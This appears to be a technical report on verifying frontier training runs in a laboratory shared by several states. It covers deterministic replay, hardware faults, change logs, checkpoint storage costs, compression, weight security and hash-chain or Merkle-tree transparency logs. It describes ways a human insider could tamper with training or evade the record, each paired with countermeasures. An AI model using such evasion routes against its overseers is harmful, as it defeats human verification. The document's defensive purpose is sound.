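This test can take a long time. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed, some gave a wrong result in every replay and others in only one in 100 million. The partners could repeat a step thousands of times on a chip that rarely fails and see nothing wrong. The laboratory should still keep suspect chips, since their error rate usually rises with further use.

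To reproduce a hardware fault, a replay must also include the faulty machine. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in a run on 1,024 machines that disappeared when engineers replayed the run on 512, because the smaller replay left out the faulty machine. A replay on other machines can detect a mismatch, but identifying a hardware cause may require the original chip.

The fault is easier to catch during the run. ByteDance's system splits the copies of the model into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. This added less than 4% to the training time in tests on up to 512 GPUs. If the halves disagree and nobody can tell which is right, a third set of machines breaks the tie. Meituan instead repeats part of the attention calculation on the same chip when the chip would otherwise be idle.

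A shared laboratory should log the result of every such check, including passes. If it finds an unexplained mismatch early, it can discard the affected steps and rerun them, and the partners don't have to decide whether a fault or a person caused it. If it finds the mismatch a year later, all the training after those steps depends on them and would have to be repeated too.

### Changes that the initial configuration does not predict

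Hardware faults are only one reason why a large run departs from its plan. Google reports that about 4.5% of the steps it computed were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. A record of the initial settings would show none of them. The main kinds of unplanned change are:

- **Crashes and restarts.** Meituan's system recovered from 20 faults in 30 days without human help. The record must show which checkpoint each restart loaded.
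- **Changed chip counts.** During the Gemini run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. The system continued with fewer chips until the failed group recovered. Google does not say whether the batch shrank or the remaining chips took on more work, but either would normally change the sums.
- **Network changes.** Zheng and colleagues warn that a failed network card can make the communication software choose another way of adding numbers. ByteDance fixes the method in advance to prevent this.
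- **Abandoned branches.** Marin's team gave up around 30,000 steps of training when it went back to change its shuffling method.
- **Changed settings.** Marin's temporary cut in batch size is one example. Engineers may also lower the learning rate when training becomes unstable.
- **Changed data.** Developers add or replace datasets partway through, and may skip batches that seem to cause trouble.

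A run is harder to replay when its chip count changes. With several interruptions an hour, even a short segment may include more than one machine layout, and the replay has to switch layouts at the same steps as the original run. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the training error more than a defective GPU did. The partners would need either enough matching machines for each layout or software like OPEN-1B's, which lets one device do the work of many in turn.

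After a rollback with skipped batches, the step number also no longer matches the position in the data. Suppose the training error jumps at step 12,400, and the engineers return to step 12,000 and skip 500 batches. Step 12,000 first read batch 12,000, but now it reads batch 12,500. The record will contain two versions of the 400 steps from 12,000 to 12,400, so every step needs a branch number as well as a step number.

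The laboratory should also keep the log and hashes of the abandoned branch. Otherwise an insider could try several continuations, keep the one that suits them, and leave no sign of the others.

### What to log for each change

A useful log entry for a shared laboratory would contain the fields below. The example uses the invented rollback above and adds a lower learning rate.

| Field | Example |
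|---|---|
| Entry and branch | Entry 412, which starts branch 7 from branch 6 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:05:12 UTC |
| First step affected | 12,000 |
| Old value | Learning rate 0.00020, next batch 12,000 |
| New value | Learning rate 0.00015, next batch 12,500 |
| State before and after | Hash of the state at step 12,400, and hash of the checkpoint loaded for step 12,000 |
| Software and layout | No change |
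| Reason | Training error doubled near step 12,400, with the alert attached |
| Author | Name and signature of the engineer |
| Approval | Name and signature of an engineer from another partner |

The training software should log each change itself, using the values actually in effect, and block any change that has no log entry. Engineers who write the log from memory may give only an approximate training step, as Marin did for one change to its data.

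The first seven fields let someone repeat the change. The partners cannot confirm the reason, author or approval by replaying the run, but these fields show them whom to ask if the change later looks suspicious. Because another partner must approve the change, an insider also needs an accomplice or a convincing excuse.

When chips fail several times an hour, nobody can sign off on each failure. For automatic changes, the record can list the program and its version as the author, and cite a rule that the partners agreed on before the run as the approval. The rule might allow the system to drop a failed group of chips but not to change the data. Even at five interruptions an hour, a 90-day run would produce only 10,800 entries, which would take about 22 megabytes at two kilobytes each.

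### Does the software have to stay frozen?

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes checks that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres. One practical objection to proposals that rely on rerunning work bit for bit is that exact replay breaks if any part of the software, including vendors' closed code, varies or changes in an update. A developer would have to freeze its software or retest it after every update for as long as the rules apply.

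Zhou and colleagues partly agree. They call bitwise determinism fragile when a company uses several generations of chips with different drivers and libraries, and say a single library update can break it. They also consider controlling every source of variation too costly for production, if it is possible at all. OpGuard therefore keeps the random draws, library kernels and communication order fixed, but does not control thread timing. If timing changes the result of a custom kernel, Zhou and colleagues treat that as a bug to repair.

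Some developers report already doing much of this work in production. Meituan kept its operations deterministic through a complete run, and ByteDance leaves its deterministic settings on during normal training. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's closed matrix library with its own, mainly so that a token's result would not depend on its place in the batch. These companies did so for their own reasons, which suggests that faster debugging makes up for at least part of the effort.

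Some updates do not change the bits. Zhou and colleagues got matching bits from runs whose code was several versions apart, and they use the same comparison to check whether an update has changed the calculation. A laboratory could run the same few steps before and after each update and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, it can still install the update, as long as it logs the step and saves both versions. The replay then uses the old software up to that step and the new software after it.

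The partners need to preserve old software and the chips and drivers that can run it, but the laboratory does not have to keep training with that software. This is reasonable for a year or two if the partners set aside spare machines, but it gets harder as chips wear out and vendors drop support.

The objection is much stronger against a rule for every AI developer in a country than against a shared laboratory. Each developer would have to find or write deterministic versions of its own kernels, and copying another company's model may not be enough, as AMD's trouble with its DeepSeek-V4 kernels shows. A shared laboratory has one main software stack and can require determinism from the start.

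## Checkpoint size, cadence and storage cost

To replay part of a run a year later, the partners need the checkpoint from the start of that part, as well as the old software and machines. Checkpoints take up far more space than anything else in the training record, so the laboratory has to decide how many to keep.

### How large a checkpoint is

A checkpoint's size depends almost entirely on the number of weights and how many bytes the run saves for each. With Adam, the master copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages take 12 bytes per weight and the working copy takes 2, so a model with a trillion weights has checkpoints of about 14 terabytes.

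Real checkpoints come close to this. Maurya and colleagues measured 173 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion weights. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the Korean company Lablup on a cluster of 504 GPUs, gives about 1.3 terabytes for a model with 102 billion. Both work out to about 13 bytes per weight.

Muon needs less space because it keeps only one running value per weight. Some runs also save space by storing the optimizer's values in 16 or 8 bits.

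| Optimizer state during the run | Bytes per weight | Checkpoint for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, two 32-bit averages | 14 | 14 terabytes |
| Adam, two 16-bit averages | 10 | 10 terabytes |
| Adam, two 8-bit averages | Slightly over 8 | Slightly over 8 terabytes |
| Muon, one 32-bit momentum | 10 | 10 terabytes |
| Muon, one 16-bit momentum | 8 | 8 terabytes |

Every row includes the working copy. Leaving it out saves 2 terabytes.

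*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an open model with 379 billion weights. The published final weights take 758 gigabytes, or 2 bytes per weight. A full training checkpoint with the Adam optimizer would take about 5.3 terabytes, seven times as much. The institute has published 68 checkpoints. At that size, 68 full training checkpoints would take about 360 terabytes.

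A checkpoint of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, would take 22 terabytes with Adam. DeepSeek used Muon for most of the weights, which reduces this to about 16 terabytes if the momentum is stored in 32 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. Its checkpoints would take 39 terabytes with Adam and 28 with Muon.

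Developers have another reason to shrink the optimizer state, because it also takes up chip memory during training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), using Adam for a new group of weights would have taken much more memory than the method DeepSeek chose, which keeps only momentum. DeepSeek found that this method also worked better.

### Checkpoints for recovering from crashes

If engineers need a checkpoint only for crash recovery, they can delete it soon after saving the next one. The TierCheck system by Han and colleagues frequently saves small updates in each machine's memory and in a neighbouring machine's memory. It writes a complete checkpoint to permanent storage less often, and deletes the older copies in memory once that checkpoint is safely stored.

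A replay checkpoint has to contain the whole training state from a single step and last for years. It can load slowly, unlike a recovery checkpoint, which needs to last only hours.

Some recovery methods do not meet that last condition. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves a layer only when it has changed enough since its last save, or when the saved version gets too old. After a crash, the system combines the latest saved version of each layer, so one layer may come from step 5,000 and another from step 4,800. Saving layers selectively made the checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller in total, and the training error after a restart stayed within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's.

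The combined model is good enough for recovery, but it never existed at any step of the original run, so an exact replay cannot start from it. If the laboratory resumes training from it, the record has to include the full combined state.

#### The Young/Daly rule

Engineers often use the Young/Daly rule to choose how often to save for recovery. Let T be the time between checkpoints, δ the time it takes to save one, and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses up a share δ/T of the running time. A failure is equally likely at any moment, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, which costs a share T/(2M). The total loss is:

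δ/T + T/(2M)

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2 × δ × M)

Lablup applied this rule to 55 days of training on its cluster, in which it detected 523 checkpoints. The run failed every 56.2 hours on average, or about every 202,000 seconds. In the longest phase, a save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was √(2 × 18 × 202,000), or about 2,700 seconds (45 minutes). The operators actually saved about every 134 minutes. They later trained on longer texts, with different intervals:

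| Length of the training texts | Save time | Actual interval | Best interval | Time lost at the actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 18 seconds | 133.5 minutes | 44.9 minutes | 2.20% |
| 32,000 tokens | 31.7 seconds | 199 minutes | 59.7 minutes | 3.22% |
| 100,000 tokens | 30 seconds | 81.5 minutes | 58.1 minutes | 1.82% |

In the first phase, the interval between saves was three times too long, but this did little harm. Saving every 45 minutes would have cut the loss from 2.2% to about 1.3%. These figures are approximate because Lablup inferred the save times from measurements taken every 30 seconds, and because failures were not spread evenly over time.

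The cluster's storage grew by about 510 terabytes over the 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. Storing all 523 checkpoints would have taken about 680 terabytes, so the operators may have kept as many as three-quarters of them.

#### Why the rule does not help an auditor

The Young/Daly rule sets the checkpoint interval to minimise time lost to saving and crashes. It does not account for how closely the partners want to check the run. If the machines became four times as reliable, the interval it recommends would double, even though an insider would be no less likely to tamper.

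On a large cluster, the rule produces far more checkpoints than anyone would want to keep. Lablup cites Meta's 54-day training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If a save took 30 seconds, the best interval under the rule would be about 14 minutes. The run would produce about 5,700 checkpoints, which at 14 bytes per weight would fill 32 petabytes (32,000 terabytes). For crash recovery, the laboratory would need each checkpoint only until it had safely saved the next one.

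### How many checkpoints to keep for replay

Suppose a shared laboratory uses Adam to train a model with a trillion weights for 200,000 steps. The table below compares the laboratory's cost of storing checkpoints with the partners' cost of replaying one segment.

The prices are rough assumptions. Large cloud providers have listed ordinary online storage at around two cents per gigabyte per month for years. At the scale of the Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs running for 54 days use about 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Spread over 200,000 steps, that is about $210 per step.

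| What the laboratory keeps | Full checkpoints | Size | Storage for a year | Replaying one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100th step | 2,000 | 28 petabytes | $6.7 million | $21,000 |
| Every 1,000th step | 200 | 2.8 petabytes | $670,000 | $210,000 |
| Every 10,000th step | 20 | 280 terabytes | $67,000 | $2.1 million |
| Only a 32-byte hash of every step | None | 6.4 megabytes | Under one cent | $42 million, since the replay has to start at step 0 |

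Keeping the checkpoint from every 1,000th step for a year would cost about 1.6% as much as the training, and keeping every 100th would cost about 16%. Archive storage has typically cost about a twentieth as much as online storage, though it can take hours to read back. At that price, even the 28 petabytes for every 100th step would cost about $340,000 a year. If a shared laboratory did not trust a cloud provider with its weights, it would have to buy its own disks. The 504-GPU cluster had about 2.3 petabytes of storage, slightly less than the 2.8 petabytes needed to keep every 1,000th step.

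Saving checkpoints further apart takes less storage but makes each check longer. To check one suspicious step, the partners have to replay from the last kept checkpoint before it. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, replaying the full interval would take about 6.5 hours on as many GPUs as the original run used. With a hundredth as many GPUs, it would take about 27 days, and the replay software would have to imitate the original machine layout.

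The partners can balance these two costs much as the Young/Daly rule balances saving against lost work. At the assumed prices, storing one checkpoint for a year costs as much as 16 steps of training. If the partners expect to replay *q* segments, the total cost is lowest when the spacing in steps is:

√(16 × 200,000 / q)

The checkpoint spacing comes to about 1,800 steps for a single replay, 570 for ten and 180 for a hundred. It would be wider if checkpoints were stored for longer, and closer if storage were cheaper.

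#### What hashes add

At any of these checkpoint spacings, the laboratory should also keep a hash of the training state at every step. The hashes take almost no space, although computing them can slow training, as it did for OPEN-1B. During a bit-exact replay, comparing hashes shows the first step at which the replay differs from the original run.

A hash cannot replace a missing checkpoint. Suppose a replay of a 1,000-step segment stops matching the original run at step 300. All its later hashes will differ too, so the partners would need the original state at step 300 to check the other 700 steps, but the laboratory kept only the hash of that state.

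A hardware fault can therefore leave the rest of a segment unchecked, and an insider could hide an edit there. At the rate ByteDance reported, a run of 21 million GPU-hours would have about 11 silent hardware errors. If the laboratory caught none of them during training, they could affect 11 of 200 segments (5.5%) at the wide spacing, or 11 of 2,000 (0.55%) at the close spacing. Leaving a smaller share of the run unchecked may be a stronger reason for close spacing than the cost of replay.

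The laboratory could also save a full checkpoint whenever something happens that the partners might later dispute, such as a rollback, a change of data or a failed hardware check. Fifty extra checkpoints would add 700 terabytes.

### Keeping few checkpoints and regenerating the rest

If replay is bit-exact, the laboratory can delete most checkpoints and regenerate them later. Suppose it keeps the checkpoint from every 10,000th step and the partners want to examine step 43,000. They load the checkpoint from step 40,000, train for 3,000 steps and compare the resulting hash with the one recorded for step 43,000. If the hashes match, they have recovered the original checkpoint exactly.

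At $210 per step, this costs about $630,000, nearly as much as storing every 1,000th checkpoint for a year. Regenerating is therefore cheaper if disputes are rare, but not if the partners expect to check the run often.

Regeneration does not work with tolerance-based replay, because the hashes would not match and the partners could not tell whether drift or tampering was the cause. A laboratory without bit-exact replay therefore has to store every checkpoint it might want to start from.

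Even with bit-exact replay, a laboratory should be careful about deleting checkpoints, because a replay that starts before an unnoticed hardware fault cannot regenerate the states after it. The safest checkpoints to delete are those that a replay has already reproduced. Replay also requires matching machines, so the laboratory should recreate any checkpoints it still wants before those machines go out of service.

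A laboratory could instead save the gradient from every step and rebuild later states by reapplying the optimizer, without repeating the other training computations. According to Sun and colleagues, a system called LowDiff does this for crash recovery. But uncompressed 16-bit gradients for a trillion weights would take 2 terabytes per step, so seven steps would take as much space as a full checkpoint. Rebuilding the states also would not show that the gradients came from the recorded data.

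### Compressing checkpoints

Lossless compression shrinks a file but lets software restore the original exactly, so it is safe for bit-exact replay. In *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, Waddington and Constantinescu (2024) used it on the differences between successive checkpoints of six published models.

The 16-bit format BF16 represents 0.25 as 0011111010000000, and the next larger number, about 0.252, as 0011111010000001. Only the last bit differs, so the bitwise difference is fifteen zeros and a one. Late in training, most weights change very little between checkpoints, so the differences contain many zeros. The software groups the more stable halves of all the numbers together, then gives the most common patterns the shortest codes.

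This method reduced the data to about 60% of its original size. In samples from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, it compressed the differences between weights to about 40% of their original size early in training and to less than 10% near the end. If it reduced full checkpoints to 60%, the 2.8 petabytes in the example would become about 1.7. But these results are mainly for weights, and most of a full checkpoint is optimizer state, which may compress less well.

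Storing differences also makes later checkpoints depend on earlier ones. One damaged file makes it impossible to rebuild any checkpoint between it and the next complete one, so the laboratory should store complete checkpoints at regular intervals.

*BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger savings. For the 16-bit working copy, its lossless method uses one bit per weight to mark whether it has changed since an earlier checkpoint, and stores a new 2-byte value only if it has. If 15% of the weights have changed, this takes 0.125 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.425 bytes per weight instead of 2. If almost none have changed, the file is nearly 16 times smaller. In a test on a small language model, the file was at least eight times smaller for the ten steps after the earlier checkpoint.

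This would save very little in a record for replay. Kept checkpoints may be 1,000 steps apart, and many more weights will have changed by then. The method saves nothing once 93.75% of the weights have changed. It also applies only to the working copy, which accounts for 2 of the 14 bytes and which the laboratory can leave out.

#### Lossy compression

For the other 12 bytes, Peng and colleagues use lossy compression, which permanently discards some information. Their software sorts the 32-bit values into up to 16 groups and rounds each value to one of 256 levels within its group. Each value then takes 1.5 bytes instead of 4, so the 12 bytes become 4.5. Peng and colleagues found that resuming training from such a checkpoint affected the training error by about 4.5%.

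A bit-exact replay cannot start from such a file. If one of Adam's averages was 0.00512 and the software rounded it to 0.005, the replay would differ from the original from the next update onward. The partners in a tolerance-based replay would have to widen the tolerance to allow for the rounding, giving an insider more room to hide an edit.

An exact record can still use lossy compression if the original run continues from the compressed state. After saving a compressed checkpoint, the laboratory loads it back into the chips and trains from there. The rounding is then part of the run, and the stored file contains exactly the numbers that the next step used. To check the segment before the checkpoint, the partners replay up to that step, apply the same compression and compare hashes. The record must include the compression code and list every step that used it.

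However, each kept checkpoint disturbs the training. A 4.5% effect repeated 200 times would probably be unacceptable, so the laboratory would need a less disruptive method, such as rounding the averages to 16 bits. A run that keeps its optimizer state in 16 or 8 bits throughout avoids the problem, because its checkpoints are already small and exact.

### Guarding the stored weights

Every full checkpoint contains a working copy of the model, so a shared laboratory that keeps its model secret has to guard 200 copies for as long as it stores them. Guarding them hardly matters for an open model like K2-Horizon, because anyone can download the weights.

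Early checkpoints are of little use to a thief, but those from the end of the run may be nearly as capable as the finished model. These late checkpoints may also predate the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who also takes the optimizer state could continue the training smoothly.

The size of a checkpoint offers only limited protection against theft. A thief needs only the 16-bit weights, which take up 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out in under half an hour. The laboratory should store old checkpoints on machines with no outside connection, or at least one too slow to move terabytes unnoticed. It should also log every read of these checkpoints.

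The partners also have to prevent an insider from destroying checkpoints, because a hash can reveal that someone has altered a file but cannot restore the original. If replay is bit-exact, deleting one checkpoint only forces the partners to start from an earlier one, but otherwise the deletion may permanently remove the evidence for that segment of the run.

A second complete copy guards against loss, but it doubles the storage and gives a thief another target. Three partners could instead encrypt each checkpoint and split the result into three parts, any two of which are enough to rebuild it. Each part is half the size of the checkpoint, so 2.8 petabytes of checkpoints would take 4.2 petabytes of storage, compared with 5.6 for two complete copies.

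The partners can divide the decryption key in the same way, so that no delegation can open a checkpoint alone. They would combine the parts only inside the facility where they run replays. Two delegations could still read the weights together, but requiring all three parts would let the delegation under suspicion block an investigation by withholding its own.

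## Committing to the record: hash chains, Merkle trees and transparency logs

A hash exposes a change to a checkpoint, or to any other part of the training record, only if the partners received the hash before the change. Suppose an insider secretly adds 500 poisoned documents to the data at step 120,000. A replay from the official record would not match the original run, because the record lacks those documents. But an insider with administrator rights could later add them to the manifest and recompute the batch hashes. The replay would then match, and the documents would look like part of the approved dataset. A record written after the run is even weaker evidence, because its author already knows which model the replay must produce.

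The remedy is to send hashes out of the laboratory during training. If the partners receive the manifest's hash before the first step and each batch's hash within a minute of its use, the insider cannot later change the manifest or a batch without causing a mismatch with the hashes the partners hold. The documents and weights stay secret.

### Building one log entry

Take the model with a trillion weights and 200,000 training steps from the storage example, and suppose the laboratory logs every step:

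1. Each chip cuts its part of the training state into chunks of fixed size and hashes every chunk.
2. The system puts the chunk hashes in a fixed order and hashes the whole list, which gives one 32-byte hash for the entire state.
3. It adds hashes of the batch, the total gradient, the settings in force, and the code and environment.
4. It adds the step number, the branch number and the hash of the previous entry.
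5. It signs the entry and sends it to the partners, who note when it arrived.

The signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows which machine or person made the entry.

Cutting the state into chunks makes hashing fast enough because many chips can work in parallel. The weights and Adam's averages take up 12 terabytes, which one processor hashing a gigabyte per second would need more than three hours to get through. At the same speed, 16,384 chips with equal shares would finish in less than a second. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that fine-tune models, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPUs and leaves only the short list of chunk hashes to an ordinary processor. This avoids the copying that slowed OPEN-1B's hashing.

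The order of the chunks has to follow their position in the model, not the chip that holds them. Otherwise the same weights would give a different hash whenever the machine layout changed. Before the run, engineers should also decide exactly which bytes go into each hash. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) kept a hashed log while training small networks to play simple control games, and partway through had to redefine which parts of an entry the hash covered.

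Because each entry contains the hash of the one before, the entries form a hash chain:

h(t) = H( t ‖ state ‖ batch ‖ gradient ‖ settings ‖ code ‖ h(t−1) )

H is the hash function, the bars mean the items are joined end to end, and each word stands for the hash of that item. If somebody changes the batch in entry 120,000, h(120,000) changes, and so do the 80,000 hashes after it. Anyone who holds the latest hash can detect a change anywhere in the history.

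That protection depends on who holds the latest hash. If only the laboratory holds it, an insider can alter the record and recompute all 200,000 links on a laptop in about a second. An intact chain can also describe training that never took place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that lists the documents used in each step, with a commitment to the resulting weights. An auditor checks the dataset's hash, the links of the chain, the first and last weights, and whether the recorded test results agree with the entries. None of these checks reruns any training, so invented entries could pass all of them if they agreed with each other.

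### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the latest hash of a chain, the partners need every entry since then. A Merkle tree, which joins hashes in pairs until only one is left, makes the check much shorter. This is the tree for seven log entries, where L1 is the hash of entry 1 and each letter is the hash of the two items below it:

```
              root
            /      \
          D          E
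        /   \       /  \
       A     B     C    L7
      / \   / \   / \
     L1 L2 L3 L4 L5 L6
```

Suppose a partner holds the root and wants to confirm that entry 4 is in the log. The laboratory sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes L3, A and E. The partner hashes the entry to get L4, joins L3 and L4 to get B, joins A and B to get D, and joins D and E to get the root. If the result matches the partner's root, entry 4 is in the log at that position and with that content. The partner learns nothing about the other six entries except a few hashes.

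Each extra hash in an inclusion proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Eighteen hashes are enough for 262,144 entries, so a proof for a run of 200,000 steps needs at most 18, or 576 bytes. The saving is larger for the training data. With 34 hashes, the laboratory can prove that a particular document belongs to a dataset of 11.1 billion without revealing any of the others.

A consistency proof shows that new entries were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. After four entries, the root of the log above was D. A partner who kept D needs only E to compute the new root. If the result matches the log's new root, the first four entries are unchanged. The proof is a little longer when the old log does not fill a complete part of the tree. After three entries, the root was the hash of A and L3, so the partner needs L3, L4, A and E. The partner rebuilds the old root from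 A and L3, and computes the new root from all four hashes. For 200,000 entries, a consistency proof has at most 19 hashes.

Real logs also mark each hash as belonging to either an entry or a join. Without the mark, someone could present the pair of hashes under A as a log entry.

#### A whole run in one tree

Berghoff proposed in 2020 to record a training run in a single Merkle tree with five branches: a description of the file format, the network design, the training method, a numbered list of data hashes, and the checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the tree holds the number of steps completed, the weights, the indices of the data items used before the next checkpoint, and extras such as the state of the random number generator. The developer signs the root. To check one segment of the run, an auditor verifies the signature, uses inclusion proofs to confirm that the opened items are in the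 tree, checks the data against its hashes, and repeats the training for that segment. The developer can keep the rest of the data private.

At today's scale, the tree would need larger chunks than the 16 weights per node that Berghoff suggests. Grouping 16 weights makes the stored hashes about half as large as the weights, or roughly 2 terabytes per checkpoint for a trillion weights. With one-megabyte chunks, the hashes would take about 130 megabytes.

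Timing is a bigger problem for a shared laboratory. The tree contains the final weights and the total number of steps, so nobody can compute its root until training ends. Until then, an insider can change anything in it.

*SciCheck* has the trainer commit earlier, by posting a plan with the data, network design and settings before the run. The trainer then posts one Merkle root for the checkpoints of each epoch (one pass through the data). The ledger also keeps failed attempts, so a trainer can't quietly discard a rejected run. But a frontier run may go through most of its data only about once, in which case a root per epoch would arrive near the end of the run. The partners should set the interval between roots in minutes instead.

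### Transparency logs and witnesses

Someone outside the insider's control has to hold the roots. The web has had a similar problem with certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached, say, a bank's real website. Certificate authorities issue them, but an authority that makes a mistake or is controlled by an attacker can issue a certificate for the bank's website to an impostor, and the bank might never find out.

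*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes public logs that hold issued certificates in a Merkle tree. When a log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. Anyone with the timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the operator cannot supply the proof, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. A website's owner, such as a bank, can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. A certificate authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the logs make it hard to hide.

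A dishonest operator can still show different versions of the log to different people, who wouldn't notice because each version would be consistent with itself. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues treat every log as a third party that users must trust, and leave the remedy outside the protocol.

Newer designs add witnesses, independent parties who remember the last root they signed. When the log grows, a witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. To maintain two versions of the log, the operator would need witnesses willing to sign both. A witness does not need to see the entries, so witnessing takes very little computing power and reveals no secrets.

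### What AI developers log today

The tools developers already use for AI models mostly cover the finished model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the best-known one, an open-source project also called Sigstore. It gives the training software a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and records the certificate and signature in a transparency log, so a rogue insider cannot release a model in the company's name without leaving a trace. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files. The format works with an organisation's own keys or a private Sigstore log, which would suit a laboratory that keeps its model secret. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which published the format, also describes a model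 hub that logs every signing event.

None of this would expose an insider who altered the model during training, because the company would then sign the altered model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says the purpose is to detect tampering that happens after training. Google's (2025) guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised, which is the point in dispute in a shared laboratory.

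The IETF has also published a more general standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how to log signed statements about products of any kind. A laboratory could write its log entries in this form, but it would have to define their contents itself. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a format specifically for AI, with stages running from the origin of the training data to the signed weights and then the model's outputs. It was one person's draft, and it expired in October 2026.

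Research systems cover more of the run itself. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) collects a machine-learning pipeline's log entries in a Merkle tree and regularly posts the root to a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, while the entries stay private. Liu and Sharma's system keeps a signed hash chain with one entry per weight update.

| System | What it commits to | When | Covers the run? |
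|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore model signing | Files of the finished model | After training | No |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Any signed statement | Whenever the issuer signs | Only if the laboratory defines the entries |
| *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* | Logged pipeline events | At intervals | As far as the pipeline logs it |
| *SciCheck* | Plan and checkpoints | Plan beforehand, checkpoints after each epoch | Yes |
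| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | States at chosen points in fine-tuning | During training | Yes, for fine-tuning |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Data, weights, optimizer state and gradients | Every step | Yes |
| Liu and Sharma | Data, weights and optimizer state | Every step | Yes |

Donaghy and colleagues tested their system on a model of about 1.6 billion weights, and Liu and Sharma tested theirs on one of about 2 billion. A shared laboratory would therefore have to build its own log of the run, but could take the Merkle tree, the proofs and the signing software from existing tools.

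### A log for a laboratory run by several states

Suppose five states run the laboratory. Each keeps a witness machine on its own territory, with its own signing key and a full copy of the log. An entry contains at most eight 32-byte hashes, a signature and some numbers, which together take about 300 bytes. A log of 200,000 steps therefore fits in 60 megabytes, which every state can easily store.

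Before training, the members check and sign the hashes of the data manifest, the code and the planned settings. They choose the random seed only after signing. Each member picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are published, the members reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit into the seed. If at least one member picked at random, nobody, including an insider, can steer the seed to a convenient value. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this method for a different purpose.

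During training, the log sends each new entry to all five members and publishes a new root every minute. Each member checks the consistency proof and signs the root. A root counts once four members have signed it. Any two groups of four out of five share at least three members, so two conflicting histories could count only if at least three members signed both, and their signatures would prove that they did. With a threshold of three, a single dishonest member could make two histories possible, and with a threshold of five, any member could stop the log by refusing to sign.

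The members should also send each other the roots they have signed. If the laboratory shows one delegation a different history, the members will discover the conflict at the next exchange, even before anyone counts signatures.

When training ends, the members compare the hash of the released weights with the last entry. If the laboratory makes the weights a separate branch of the state's Merkle tree, it can prove this match without revealing the optimizer state. From then on, an ordinary model signature can protect the file.

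### What a commitment cannot show

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since a certain time, but not that the record was true. Liu makes this distinction for training logs, where an intact chain and a successful replay of the logged events cannot prove that whoever recorded them was honest.

Like a replay, the log does not protect against documents that an insider poisoned before anyone hashed them. Berghoff gives the same warning about the hash tree. The commitment still helps the investigation, because the insider cannot remove the documents later and the log records who submitted them.

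An insider who controls the software could also make it hash the official batch and then pass a different one to the chips. The log would look flawless, but a replay of that step would show that the committed weights do not follow from the committed batch. Liu and Sharma accept that their scheme requires trust in the hashing instead of the training. Berghoff describes a larger version of this attack, in which the record gives a normal number of steps between two checkpoints although the trainer ran many more, on poisoned data. Logging every step makes this harder, since the extra steps take time and the members can see when entries arrive, but only a replay can rule it out.

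An insider could also exploit late entries. If 200,000 steps take 54 days, each takes about 23 seconds, so an entry that arrives an hour late leaves time for about 150 steps. Somebody with enough spare chips could try several continuations in that hour and log the most useful one. The members should therefore set a deadline for entries and investigate every gap. The laboratory can also include the latest co-signed root in each entry, which proves that nobody prepared the entry before that root existed. The root and the arrival time together show when the entry was made to within a minute or two.

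The laboratory may also fail to open a commitment when the partners ask, and it could falsely blame a disk failure. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that deterrence weakens if a cheater can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and that an agreement will collapse if its members treat every malfunction as cheating. It recommends that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate anomalies. For a shared laboratory, one sensible rule would be to treat a segment as unverified if the laboratory can't or won't open its commitment, and to retrain from the last verified checkpoint if the segment matters enough.

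#### Guessing what is behind a hash

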